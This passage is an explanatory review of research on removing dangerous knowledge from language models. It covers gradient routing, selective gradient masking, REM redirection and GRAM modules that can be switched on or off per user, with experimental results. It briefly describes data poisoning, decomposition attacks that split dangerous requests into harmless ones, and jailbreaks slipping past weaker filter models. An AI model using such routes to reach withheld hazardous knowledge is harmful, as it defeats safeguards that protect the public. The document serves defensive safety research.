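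Negative factors may add to this problem. Cloud and colleagues suspected an "internal tug of war", in which the original neurons learn to make routed words less likely while the added neurons learn to make them more likely, much as a and b moved in opposite directions in the example with two weights. If this were the only effect, the rise in forget loss would come mainly from suppressed words like "tree". In preliminary measurements, however, the ablated model had a higher loss on unrouted words than a model that had never seen the forget stories, and a lower loss on routed words. This makes suppression alone a less likely explanation, but it also suggests that some knowledge of the routed words stayed in the network. Cloud and colleagues regard how such models learn as an open question.

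### Removing virology from a larger model

The largest experiment came closest to the intended use. Cloud and colleagues trained a transformer of 0.7 billion parameters on about 13 billion tokens of educational web text. To make sure it learned some virology, they added about half of the papers in WMDP's biology forget set. They then chose 20 tokens, among them "virus", "RNA", "genome", "herpes" and "vaccine", and routed them to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. For these tokens, the factor on the original neurons was close enough to zero to block learning there.

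After training, they deleted the 80 neurons in each layer and fine-tuned the model for 32 steps on general web text. To test whether the model would easily regain its knowledge of virology, they trained it for another 20 steps on two of the virology papers and recorded its lowest loss on papers it had not seen.

| Text | Loss before deletion | Loss after deletion | Loss after repair and retraining |
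|---|---|---|---|
| Virology papers | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 |
| Virology papers, ignoring the 20 routed tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 | 2.738 |
| General web text | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 |

Deletion alone raised the loss on general text by 1.94 and on virology by 1.69, so it was not selective. Virology was worse affected only after the repair, when general text was within 0.03 of its original loss and virology was still 0.18 above it. This means the typical probability the model gave the correct next token was about 17% lower than originally for virology and 3% lower for general text. The gap was almost as large for words outside the list of 20, so the model had lost more than the listed words.

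However, this comparison favoured the method, because the repair used many different passages of general text, whereas the virology training repeated the same two examples. A reader pointed this out in a comment on the forum post *Gradient Routing*, which summarises the paper. Cloud and colleagues agreed and retrained the model on its original mixture of text, which included virology. Performance on general text again recovered almost fully, and the loss on virology ended about 0.1 above its original level, so the effect was real but small. The researchers measured only loss in this experiment, not answers to the WMDP questions, and did not compare the model with one trained on filtered data.

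### Why the first version did so much damage

Shilov and colleagues later retested the 2024 method by using it to remove knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. The fully trained model had about the same loss as a model trained on filtered data for only 20% as long, so most of the computing power was in effect wasted.

One cause is that the code above masks activations, which doesn't protect every weight. Consider a chain of two steps, h = a·x and y = c·h, where a = 1, c = 0, x = 1 and the right answer is 1. A mask of zero on h protects a, because a's gradient passes back through h. But the gradient for c is (y − 1)·h = −1, and it doesn't pass through the mask. At a learning rate of 0.5, c rises to 0.5. In a transformer, a corresponds to the weights that lead into an MLP neuron and c to those that lead out of it, so forget data can change outgoing weights that the developer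 will keep. Cloud and colleagues also left some layers without any masks, so the knowledge could also be learned there.

Masking activations also harms earlier layers. When an early layer's output changes, the original neurons in later layers respond and affect the prediction. The mask removes this effect from the early layer's gradient, so the layer's update doesn't account for it. *Selective Modularity* identifies this as the reason masking activations is such a strong intervention.

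The alternative is to run backpropagation normally and, just before the optimiser changes the weights, set the gradients of all protected weights to zero. In the two-step chain, a and c would then both stay unchanged. All other weights receive their true gradients, because the mask no longer interrupts the backward pass. When a reader of the forum post asked how much the method reduces performance, the authors replied that masking parameters in this way worked much better. *Selective Modularity* reports that it also allows routing in more layers with less damage.

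Shilov and colleagues confirmed the advantage on Wikipedia. Their version masks parameter gradients in every block, and a model trained this way fell behind an ordinary model on general knowledge by the equivalent of only about 5% of the training compute. They also tried letting forget data update the outgoing weights of the MLP and attention layers. This improved general performance but weakened removal so much that the overall trade-off was worse than with data filtering.

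Deleting the added neurons also caused damage. Retain stories had trained these neurons too, so the rest of the network came to rely on them, and it had never run without them before the deletion. *Selective Modularity* therefore proposes occasionally training the model with the removable part switched off. These training steps must not include unlabelled forget data, because the part that stays would learn it. Shilov and colleagues apply the same idea by setting the reserved weights to zero whenever the model trains on text confidently labelled as retain data.

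Other difficulties are harder to fix. Cloud and colleagues had to tune which tokens to route, how many neurons to reserve, how strongly to mask and how heavily to penalise activations. Small changes could upset the balance between removal and general performance, and according to the forum post, such tuning might be too expensive for larger models. The post describes the loss of general performance, which entangled abilities make worse, as the most likely reason for the whole approach to fail.

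Gradient routing also has to start early, because it needs labels at the moment the network learns something, and most of the network's internal structure is in place by the end of pretraining. A developer can still route new knowledge to an added module during fine-tuning. In distillation, one model learns from another's output probabilities, and a single prediction can carry both harmless and dangerous information, so it's unclear where to send the update. *Selective Modularity* suggests splitting the loss into pieces and routing each one separately, which requires an additional backward pass for every group of pieces.

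## Does routing still work when dangerous text goes unlabelled?

Gradient routing and data filtering both depend on labels that mark which text is dangerous. If a dangerous document is unlabelled, filtering leaves it in the training data, where it trains the whole network like any other text. With routing, the network may still learn its contents mainly in the reserved part, which the developer later deletes.

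### Why filters miss dangerous text

Pretraining datasets are too large for experts to read, so developers rely on automatic labels. Shilov and colleagues cite 98% recall and 44% precision for the *Deep Ignorance* filter. At those rates, filtering a dataset with 10,000 hazardous documents would miss 200 of them and remove about 12,500 harmless ones.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at Anthropic in which researchers used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained new models on the rest. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33%, measured relative to random guessing, so much of the ability remained. Documents the filter missed may not be the only reason, since a model can also learn some of this material from ordinary science.

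Missed documents may do more harm in larger models. In research on data poisoning, where an attacker plants malicious examples in the training data, the number of examples needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. Shilov and colleagues infer that filters must become more accurate as models grow to provide the same protection.

### Selective gradient masking

In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues published selective gradient masking (SGTM), a version of gradient routing designed for imperfect labels. It reserves a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every transformer block, along with their incoming and outgoing weights. Ablation later removes only these parts. The method divides the training text into three sets and treats each differently.

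| Training text | Prediction uses | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget data | The whole network | Only the reserved part |
| Unlabelled data | The whole network | All |
| Labelled retain data | Everything except the reserved part | Everything except the reserved part |

The unlabelled set holds every document whose label is uncertain, including any dangerous ones that the classifier missed. The retain set should contain only text that the classifier labels harmless with high confidence. SGTM switches off the reserved part of the network when training on the retain set, so only the weights that remain after removal could learn from a dangerous document there. Such a document would therefore do more harm than one in the unlabelled set. For this reason, Shilov and colleagues put 10% to 25% of their harmless text in the retain set and left the rest unlabelled.

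On labelled forget data, SGTM zeroes the gradients of all the weights that will be kept after removal, just before each update. This does less damage than the 2024 version's method of masking activations.

However, a weight can still move when its gradient is zero. Shilov and colleagues trained with AdamW, an optimiser that moves each weight according to a running average of its recent gradients. In their settings, each new gradient makes up a tenth of that average. If the average for a weight is −1 when a forget document arrives, the zero gradient changes it only to −0.9, so the weight still moves. This movement comes from earlier text and carries no information from the forget document, but the zeros distort the size of later steps.

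A developer could prevent this by giving each part of the network its own optimiser and pausing that optimiser whenever the part is masked. *DualOptim* (2025) proposes a related method for post-hoc unlearning, where forgetting and retaining change the same weights. It keeps separate running averages for the two goals because existing methods gave unstable results. Shilov and colleagues list only AdamW as their optimiser, so their results don't show how much separate optimisers would help SGTM.

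### How the reserved part could absorb unlabelled text

Cloud and colleagues saw the absorption effect when they routed the word "California". In their explanation, labelled examples first build useful features in the reserved part of the network. These features then help predict related unlabelled text, which reduces the error on that text, so the other weights have less to learn from it.

Suppose that in the two-weight network from the previous section, y = a·x + b·x, labelled examples have trained only b, which has reached 1, while a is still 0. The next example is unlabelled, with x = 1 and a right answer of 1. Nothing is masked, so both weights could change. But the output is already 1, so the gradient for each weight is (y − 1)·x = 0 and neither weight changes. Deleting b still leaves an output of 0.

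The result depends on how much b has already learned. If b has reached only 0.5 when the unlabelled example arrives, the gradient for each weight is −0.5. At a learning rate of 0.5, a rises to 0.25 and b to 0.75. The output is now correct, but deleting b leaves a quarter of the answer in a. If the unlabelled example comes first, both weights rise to 0.5. Later labelled examples produce no error, so they can't move the knowledge from a to b.

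Absorption also requires the reserved part to be active when the network trains on unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues compared routing with DEMix, a design that gave forget and retain stories separate MLPs and used only one of them for each story. Unlabelled forget stories went through the retain MLP, which could not use what the forget MLP had learned. Deleting the forget MLP raised the loss on forget stories only when every forget story had a label. With routing, the network used the added neurons for every prediction, and deleting them raised the forget loss even when many labels were missing. In *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, Nardo (2025) puts the rise at about 0.5 with half the stories labelled, compared with 0.3 for data filtering. With a quarter labelled, the figures were about 0.25 and 0.15.

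Nardo adds that the reserved part must be large enough to hold the dangerous knowledge, or the network will store some of it elsewhere. A reader commented on the post that gradients from unlabelled text flow back through the reserved weights and may train the layers before them. The example with two weights cannot show this problem because it has no earlier layers. The reader estimated a chance of about 63% that the network would still learn significantly more than with filtering, and suggested blocking gradients just behind the reserved weights. SGTM prevents such updates for labelled forget data but not for unlabelled data.

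### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

Shilov and colleagues used two languages so that they could control exactly how many labels were missing. They had a language model translate a collection of simple English children's stories into Spanish, then trained a 64-million-parameter transformer on both versions, a total of 1.2 billion tokens. The Spanish stories were the forget data. The reserved part of the model had one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons in each block. They then moved a growing share of the Spanish stories, chosen at random, into the unlabelled set. For comparison, they trained other models on data from which only the labelled Spanish stories had been removed.

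An ablated model can have a high loss on Spanish simply because it gives Spanish words extremely low probabilities. To correct for this, Shilov and colleagues added one adjustable number per vocabulary token to the output of each finished model. They trained these numbers to lower the loss on both languages, with 100 times as much weight on English. A model that had retained Spanish grammar and vocabulary in context could then reach a lower Spanish loss.

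With filtering, the Spanish loss fell quickly once even a few Spanish stories got through the filter. With SGTM, it fell much more slowly and stayed above the filtered model's loss at every non-zero share of missing labels. SGTM also beat the 2024 version of gradient routing on both languages at every share tested.

When 1% of the Spanish stories had no label, SGTM's final Spanish loss was almost as high as that of a model trained without any Spanish. However, its English was only about as good as the filtered model's after 80% of its training. Shilov and colleagues therefore also compared the two models when their English loss was equal. SGTM still had the higher Spanish loss, so the difference in Spanish wasn't just due to SGTM being a worse model overall.

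They also varied how often the classifier mistook English stories for Spanish. SGTM's advantage over filtering at removing Spanish was greatest when the classifier caught 40% to 80% of the Spanish text. When the classifier caught all of it, filtering removed Spanish just as well and usually left the model better at English.

### Measuring what gets through

Shilov and colleagues expressed the knowledge that stays after ablation as an equivalent amount of training text. They trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish, and recorded the Spanish loss for each amount. For any SGTM model, they could then look up how much Spanish an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss. Leakage is

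(Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs for the same loss) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run).

A leakage of 0 means the remaining weights learned nothing from the unlabelled Spanish, and 1 means they learned as much as an ordinary model would. Data filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from everything the filter misses. In one SGTM run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After ablation, the model's Spanish was as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is a leakage of about 0.007.

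For the model with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. Shilov and colleagues also trained models with 8, 18 and 34 million parameters, and leakage fell as model size increased at every share of missing labels. This trend is encouraging, but it covers only an eightfold range of very small models. The larger models also trained on more text, including more labelled Spanish. The leakage measurements also left out the correction for very low word probabilities, so leakage may look low partly because ablation suppressed certain words without removing the underlying knowledge.

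To look for absorption more directly, the researchers measured which weights a story would change if they applied no masks. They divided the size of each part's gradient by the size of its weights, since the reserved part is much smaller than the rest of the network. Spanish stories mainly updated the reserved part, and English stories mainly updated the rest. The reserved part also received much stronger updates from Spanish than from English.

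The result was less clear for the weights that stay. Under absorption, they should learn little from Spanish, but their updates from Spanish were only slightly weaker than those from English. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size, and leave this for future work. They also took these measurements from a model trained with perfect labels, so the results show that the reserved part attracts updates from Spanish text once it has specialised, but not how well it specialises when many labels are missing from the start.

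### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a transformer of 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They labelled each article with only its most likely topic, according to Wikipedia's own classifier. Biology articles, 3.7% of the text, were the forget data. The reserved part again had one attention head and 64 MLP neurons per block, this time out of 4,096 neurons. The researchers introduced no extra labelling errors, but labels for whole articles are bound to miss some biology, such as a passage on bacteria in an article about medicine.

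They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. For each model, they worked out how much computing power an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. The table gives this as a percentage of the computing power for a full training run, so a lower figure for biology means better removal.

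| Model | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment |
|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | about 5% | 93% |
| Strict filter | about 4% | 33% |
| SGTM, after ablation | about 1% | 62% |

SGTM removed more biology knowledge than the strict filter while keeping much more knowledge of related subjects. General damage to the model can't easily explain this, because such damage should have affected the related subjects too. The loss was also moderately higher across many biology words rather than extremely high on a few. Shilov and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the experiment with military articles as the forget data. SGTM needed somewhat more computing power than ordinary training to reach the same general knowledge, and it withstood hostile fine-tuning about as well as strict filtering did.

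The SGTM model still lost far more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment than the model trained with the weak filter, although both trained on articles about those subjects. Some of what the SGTM model learned from these articles probably went into the reserved part, so ablation deleted it along with the biology.

The reserved part may also have been too small. Even before ablation, the model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the usual compute. This is like b never getting close to 1 in the two-weight example, so unlabelled biology keeps producing errors that the other weights can learn from. A version with 256 reserved neurons, which also let biology update the word embeddings and the outgoing MLP weights, reached 70% before ablation and 12% after it, compared with about 5% for filtering.

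The Wikipedia results all measure how well a model predicts text, not whether it can help with dangerous work. The models were too small to give useful results on WMDP.

### When the missing labels follow a pattern

In the Spanish experiment, the stories that labelling missed used the same vocabulary and grammar as the labelled ones, so the reserved part had already learned most of what it needed to predict them. Roland and colleagues also found that GRAM removed more than filtering when half of all training data had no label, but they list non-random label errors as an open question.

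A real classifier is likely to miss certain kinds of text repeatedly. It might overlook papers in a language it handles badly, work that uses unusual names for a pathogen, or a technique invented after it was trained. Routing can fail on such text, as a network with two inputs shows. Suppose each input has one ordinary weight and one reserved weight, all starting at 0. The labelled examples use only the first input, and they train its reserved weight to give the right answer. The unlabelled examples use only the second input, so the network's output for them is still 0. One training step on them at a learning rate of 0.5 raises both of the second input's weights to 0.5. Ablating the reserved weight then leaves half the answer, which is no better than ordinary training would do.

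Most dangerous text falls between these cases. A paper on a virus that the labelling missed shares much of its vocabulary and biology with labelled papers, and the reserved part of the network could absorb that shared knowledge. Details specific to that virus are more likely to end up in the rest of the network, and they may be the ones a developer wants to remove.

In some experiments, the labels follow a pattern. When Cloud and colleagues routed only 20 virology words, ablation also made other words in virology papers harder to predict. But those words appeared alongside the routed ones, so the network was likely to learn them together. The Wikipedia experiment provides similar evidence, because its labels always missed biology inside medical articles. Shilov and colleagues found that the model trained with SGTM learned less biology from such articles than the model trained with the weak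 filter. However, the classifier that labelled the training articles also sorted the test articles. If it regularly misclassified one branch of biology, the biology test would contain little of that branch and could not show whether SGTM had removed it.

A stricter experiment would remove every label from one branch of biology, such as virology, keep the labels for the rest, and then test the ablated model on that branch alone. This would show how far absorption extends beyond the labelled examples.

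### Redirecting bad data after training

Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, apply the same idea to a model that has already finished training. They worked with image classifiers whose training data included corrupted examples, only some of which the developer had found. Adding an empty reserved part to such a model is not enough. In the example with two weights, an ordinary model might already have a = 1. If the developer adds b = 0, the output is already correct and b has nothing to learn. Absorption now works against the developer, so REM first has to remove what the original weights know:

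1. It adds new neurons with random weights.
2. It trains the original network away from its answers on the corrupted examples the developer has found, until its accuracy on them falls below a set level. This also harms its general accuracy.
3. It retrains the enlarged network on all the data to repair this harm. Each example uses the original neurons and a random selection of the new ones, but all the known corrupted examples share one selection. Meanwhile, the method keeps pushing the original neurons away from the corrupted answers.
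4. It deletes the new neurons.

The shared selection is meant to learn the corrupted pattern so well that undiscovered examples also rely on it. Schoepf and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 1,000 corrupted examples. They used three kinds of corruption: random wrong labels, labels swapped between two classes, and a small visual trigger that always led to the same wrong class. The table gives averages over all three kinds when the developer knows about 10% to 100% of the corrupted examples.

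| Method | Correct answers on corrupted examples | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 35% | 90% |
| Retraining without the known corrupted examples | 54% | 90% |
| Step 2 alone | 65% | 88% |
| REM | 81% | 91% |

Retraining without the known examples is equivalent to data filtering. It worked worst when the corruption had a regular pattern, because a few undiscovered images with the trigger were enough to teach the network to respond to it everywhere. Random wrong labels did less harm, since each affected only its own image. Dangerous knowledge is more like the trigger. Many documents repeat the same facts and methods, so a filter that misses a few may still let a model learn the subject.

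Redirection accounted for less of REM's advantage than the table suggests. Schoepf and colleagues multiplied the two accuracies to get a combined score, which was 73 for REM and 56 for step 2 alone. A version that repaired the network without redirection scored 70. They also varied how many corrupted examples the developer had found, but did not test what happens when the developer misses a whole kind of corruption. All their experiments used image classifiers. The aim was to restore correct answers, which is easier to check than whether a language model has lost a field of knowledge.

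## Can one model offer different knowledge to different users?

Deleting a model's knowledge of virology makes misuse harder, but it also takes that knowledge away from vaccine researchers. If the knowledge is stored in a removable part of the model, the developer can instead keep that part and switch it on only for users who have shown that they need it.

### Who should get an answer?

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, starts with the question of which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Both a vaccine researcher and someone who wants to help a virus evade the immune system might ask this, and a safety system that reads only the text can't tell them apart. Refusing deprives the researcher of a useful answer, but answering such questions lets an attacker split a dangerous request into many ordinary ones and combine the answers,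 which is called a decomposition attack. Users can explain in the chat why they are asking, but they may lie.

Wybitul proposes checking users outside the chat. The developer, with help from experts, sorts sensitive knowledge into categories and decides what proof users must provide for each one. In Wybitul's example, gene-editing protocols require an identity check, and questions about viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. An attacker would then need real credentials as well as clever prompts.

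To estimate how many people this would inconvenience, Wybitul searched the topics of a million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for biological keywords. About 0.85% concerned the biology of pathogens, so even a crude rule covering all of them would affect few requests. But biologists would bear nearly all of the burden. Wybitul also warns that such a system links people's identities to sensitive questions and could exclude researchers in countries that don't issue the required certificates.

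Developers can already restrict access to a whole model. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes this as a growing pattern in the industry and gives the release of Anthropic's Mythos as a prominent case. But a user who is denied access gets a weaker model for everything, including harmless work.

Another option is to filter requests. For cybersecurity, *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) suggests blocking most users from asking a model to write proof-of-concept exploits, which are programs that demonstrate a security flaw, while allowing verified researchers to do so. The knowledge stays in the model, so a jailbreak that gets past the filter can still reach it. Wybitul adds that developers often use less capable models as filters to avoid delays, and attackers can exploit the gap in capability between the filter and the main model.

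Wybitul also sketches a design that stores each category of knowledge in its own module. When a question activates the virology module, for example, the system checks whether the user may see the answer. An attacker who kept the module inactive to avoid the check would also lose access to the knowledge inside it. Nobody had tested this design when Wybitul proposed it. In the simpler designs that researchers have tested, the developer chooses which modules are on before the user asks anything. The set of knowledge domains switched on in one deployment is called its capability profile.

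### How GRAM works

In GRAM, which Roland and colleagues published in July 2026, every transformer layer has a large core MLP as well as the small extra MLPs, or modules, for sensitive domains. All of them receive the same input, and the layer adds together the outputs of those that are on:

h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in).

E₁ is the core MLP, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each mᵢ is 1 if Eᵢ is on and 0 if it is off, and m₁ is always 1. Suppose the core contributes 2.0 to one number in the layer's output and the virology module contributes 0.5. That number is 2.5 in a vetted laboratory's deployment, where the module is on, and 2.0 in the public deployment, where it is off. Four modules allow 2⁴ = 16 capability profiles.

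Unlike a mixture-of-experts model, GRAM has no router that learns where to send each token. During training, the label on the data determines which parts run and which parts learn:

- **On general text,** the core always runs and learns. Sometimes one randomly chosen module joins in and learns too. The probability of this is called core robustness.
- **On text from a sensitive domain,** the core and that domain's module make the prediction together. The module always learns from it. The core learns from it only some of the time, with a probability called auxiliary spread.

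A third setting, the auxiliary factor, controls how often the model trains on data from each sensitive domain. If it is 3, the model trains on three times as many batches from each one as it otherwise would, and correspondingly less general text, so total compute stays the same.

The core is everything outside the modules, including the attention heads and word embeddings. The core and each module have separate optimisers, an approach that Roland and colleagues credit to Shilov and colleagues.

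The auxiliary spread is meant to let some sensitive knowledge into the core. At a value of 0.5, the core learns from about half of the virology batches, which improves its general knowledge but makes virology harder to remove.

### Measuring performance with compute ratio

Roland and colleagues compare each model with a baseline, an ordinary model of the same size trained on all the data. The compute ratio is the fraction of its training that the baseline needed to match the tested model's loss on a given kind of text. A ratio of 1 means the two models predict that text equally well.

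To calculate it, they measured the baseline's loss about 100 times during training and fitted the curve

L(s) = A × (s + s₀)^(−α),

where s is the number of training steps and A, s₀ and α are constants that fit the measurements. Solving this equation for s gives the step at which the baseline reached any particular loss.

For example, suppose A is 8, s₀ is 0, α is 0.1 and the baseline trains for 10,000 steps. Its final loss is 8 × 10,000^(−0.1), or about 3.18. If a model without its virology module has a loss of 3.41, the baseline reached the same loss at step (8/3.41)^10, which is about 5,050. The compute ratio is therefore about 0.5.

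In this invented example, the ratio fell by half although the loss rose by only 7%, so a ratio of 0.5 doesn't mean that half the knowledge is gone. A ratio of 0 isn't a realistic target, because general text teaches a model a lot that helps it predict virology papers. The ratio of a filtered model, which is trained without virology papers, shows how much of this knowledge remains. A ratio can exceed 1 if a model does better than the baseline.

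### A separate adapter for each domain

A developer can also train the base model only on filtered data, freeze it, and then train a LoRA adapter for each sensitive domain. Detaching all the adapters leaves a filtered model. The developer could publish the base model and give the virology adapter only to vetted laboratories, but anyone who obtained a copy of the adapter could attach it to the public model.

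In Roland and colleagues' 800-million-parameter models, one of the MLP's weight matrices is 1,600 × 6,400, which is about 10.2 million entries. The adapter's two thin matrices for it, 1,600 × 128 and 128 × 6,400, have only about 1 million entries in total. Across all layers, each adapter has about 49 million parameters, the same as a GRAM module in a model of that size.

*AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) had already used adapters for access control, but to protect private documents. It groups documents by who is allowed to read them and trains an adapter on each group. When someone asks a question, a retrieval system picks the most relevant adapter that the person has permission to use. In the paper's example, a hospital cardiologist and a finance officer both ask what an average cardiac visit costs. The cardiologist's answer uses patient records, while the finance officer's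 uses payroll and supply costs.

Fleshman and colleagues tested this with pages from 21 websites, treating each site as a separate access group. The model read the first half of a page and predicted the second. The table gives perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 4 means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

| Base model | Correct site's adapter available | Correct site's adapter blocked | Two best-ranked adapters combined |
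|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 4.2 | 16.1 | 14.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.1 | 68.0 | 588 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.4 | 15.2 | 19.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9 | 28.2 | 34.8 |

Blocking the right adapter made the pages much harder to predict. However, the system then used another site's adapter instead of the base model alone, which may have caused some of the added difficulty. Combining two adapters also worked badly, even though the right one was among them more than 80% of the time.

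The method also makes it easier to delete documents, because the developer retrains only the adapter trained on them. Fleshman and colleagues found this up to 80 times more efficient than fine-tuning on the whole collection again. But detaching or retraining an adapter cannot remove knowledge already in the base model, and they used ordinary pretrained base models. To make hazardous knowledge removable, developers first need to filter it out of the base model's training data.

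An adapter's size partly determines how much it can learn. In *AdapterSwap*, adapters trained on fewer documents tended to predict them better, probably because they had more parameters per token. When Fleshman and colleagues retrained a single adapter on a growing collection of news, it became worse at recalling news from the first month, which they attributed to its fixed capacity.

Roland and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that LoRA may be too limited for the amount of text used in pretraining. They acknowledge that their own experiments favour LoRA, since each adapter was trained on only a small amount of text. In their 800-million-parameter models, an adapter had more than one parameter per token of its domain.

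They also tested whether the low-rank form was a disadvantage. Using 100-million-parameter models, they trained GRAM with LoRA adapters as its modules, and trained small MLPs in place of adapters on a frozen base model. With equal numbers of parameters, the form of the added part made little difference, and the training procedure mattered more.

### Switching story topics on and off

The smallest GRAM experiment used a 26-million-parameter model and 2 million simple children's stories, each labelled with one of 48 topics. Four topics had their own modules: deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. For comparison, Roland and colleagues trained five filtered models, one on only the other 44 topics and four on those 44 plus one of the removable topics.

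They also tested DEMix, which has separate MLPs but no core MLP. The table shows average compute ratios, which should be close to 1 for general stories and for topics the model should keep, and low for topics it should lose.

| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
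| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

GRAM took a single training run, and its results were very close to those of filtering. The LoRA models lost more of the removed topics but were also worse at general stories. Their base model had less training because the adapters used part of the same compute budget.

DEMix scored low on removed topics because it was a poor model overall. Each MLP had to learn basic language from its own topic's stories, and the removable topics had few stories. This makes DEMix a weak choice when sensitive text is rare, but the result is weak evidence about how it would perform on domains of similar size. Roland and colleagues left DEMix out of their larger experiments.

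The ratios behind the averages differed widely between topics. With all four modules off, GRAM's ratio was 0.61 for deadlines and 0.69 for aliens, but 0.85 for cultural traditions and 0.90 for bygone eras. The filtered model had almost the same ratios, so both models must have learned much of what they needed for the last two topics from the other stories.

In samples from the model, turning off a module changes the subject, but the language does not break down. In one story opening, a boy called Samuel wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound. He finds a small glowing alien in his yard when the alien module is on, and sees tiny silver robots working in the fields when it is off.

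Roland and colleagues also used the stories to test GRAM's settings. Raising the auxiliary spread from 0 to 1 improved the ratio for general stories from 0.90 to 0.97 and for kept topics from 0.88 to 1.04. But the ratio for removed topics rose from 0.69 to 0.89, so removal became much weaker.

Core robustness affects how well the model performs under different capability profiles. When it was 0, the ratio for general stories was 0.98 with every module off but only 0.87 with one on, because the modules had never learned to work with general text. At values from 0.4 to 0.8, both ratios were about 0.93. At 1, a module was always on during training, and the ratio with every module off fell to 0.79. The main stories experiment used an auxiliary spread of 0.3 and a core robustness of 0.5.

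In a further test, the researchers increased the number of removable topics from 4 to 20 while keeping the total amount of removable text the same. Performance on general stories and kept topics hardly changed. Removal became slightly weaker, possibly because each module had less text to learn from.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained 800-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens of educational web text, code and general scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens from each of four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised or private code. The general papers had the same format as those from the sensitive domains, so a module could not score well just by learning the format.

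They tested five capability profiles, one with every sensitive domain removed and four with one domain kept. Roland and colleagues report these average compute ratios:

| Method | General text | Kept domains | Removed domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 |

GRAM and LoRA both removed the domains about as well as filtering, with a fifth of the compute used to train the five filtered models. LoRA removed slightly more than GRAM. Their small differences on general text and kept domains were within the uncertainty of three training runs.

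An earlier abstract of the same research described a version of the method under a different name and claimed that it preserved capabilities better than LoRA. The later results don't support this claim when the model keeps one domain at a time. Roland and colleagues now call LoRA a strong baseline when its mix of training data is well chosen.

Both methods kept more knowledge of the sensitive domains than filtering did. Roland and colleagues suggest that GRAM benefits from training on all four domains, since knowledge of one can help with another. GRAM's training also drew on these domains at three or four times the normal rate, which may explain part of its advantage.

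The average for removed domains again combines very different results. With only the virology module on, GRAM's ratio was 0.07 for Lisp, 0.65 for nuclear physics and 0.76 for cybersecurity. With its cybersecurity module off, the model therefore still predicted cybersecurity papers as well as the baseline did after about three quarters of its training.

LoRA's ratio for cybersecurity was similar, at 0.72, even though its base model had trained on none of the cybersecurity papers. Ordinary web pages and code evidently contain much of the same material. A better module can't solve this problem. The developer would also have to remove some of those pages and code, and the model would lose useful knowledge of computing as a result.

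Where removing a module raised the loss, it seems to have affected mainly specialist words. In a few sentences that Roland and colleagues chose as illustrations, removing the nuclear module made "fission" and "scission" harder to predict but hardly affected the grammar. They also multiplied a module's output by a number between 0 and 1. As they raised this number, performance in the domain improved steadily and performance on general text stayed the same. LoRA adapters behaved the same way, so a developer could use either method to give partial access to a domain.

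### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The amount of general training text increased with model size, from about 1 billion to 99 billion tokens, and text from the four sensitive domains together always added another 1%. At every size, they tested a profile that kept virology and removed the other three domains. The table gives compute ratios for four of the sizes.

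| Parameters | Virology, kept: GRAM | LoRA | Filtering | Other domains, removed: GRAM | LoRA | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 400 million | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 2 billion | 1.02 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| 5 billion | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.01 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

After removal, larger models lost a larger share of the baseline's progress in the removed domains. The trend was nearly identical for all three methods. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models improve mostly by learning general language, which they can get from any text, while larger models learn more specialist knowledge, which they can't get from general text alone. They also caution that this loss is measured against a baseline that itself improves with size. In absolute terms, a larger model is still better at the removed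 domains than a smaller one.

GRAM's ratio of 1.51 for virology at 5 billion parameters doesn't fit the pattern, and Roland and colleagues attribute it to a change in the training procedure. Large models train on batches that are too big to process at once, so the software splits each batch into smaller pieces and adds up their gradients before updating the weights. In GRAM's smaller runs, all the pieces in one update contained the same kind of text. This made the modules learn less well, so the researchers raised the auxiliary factor to 3 or 4 to compensate.

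The 5-billion-parameter run mixed different kinds of text within each update while keeping each module's gradients separate. This solved the original problem, but the auxiliary factor stayed high, so the model learned more virology than intended.

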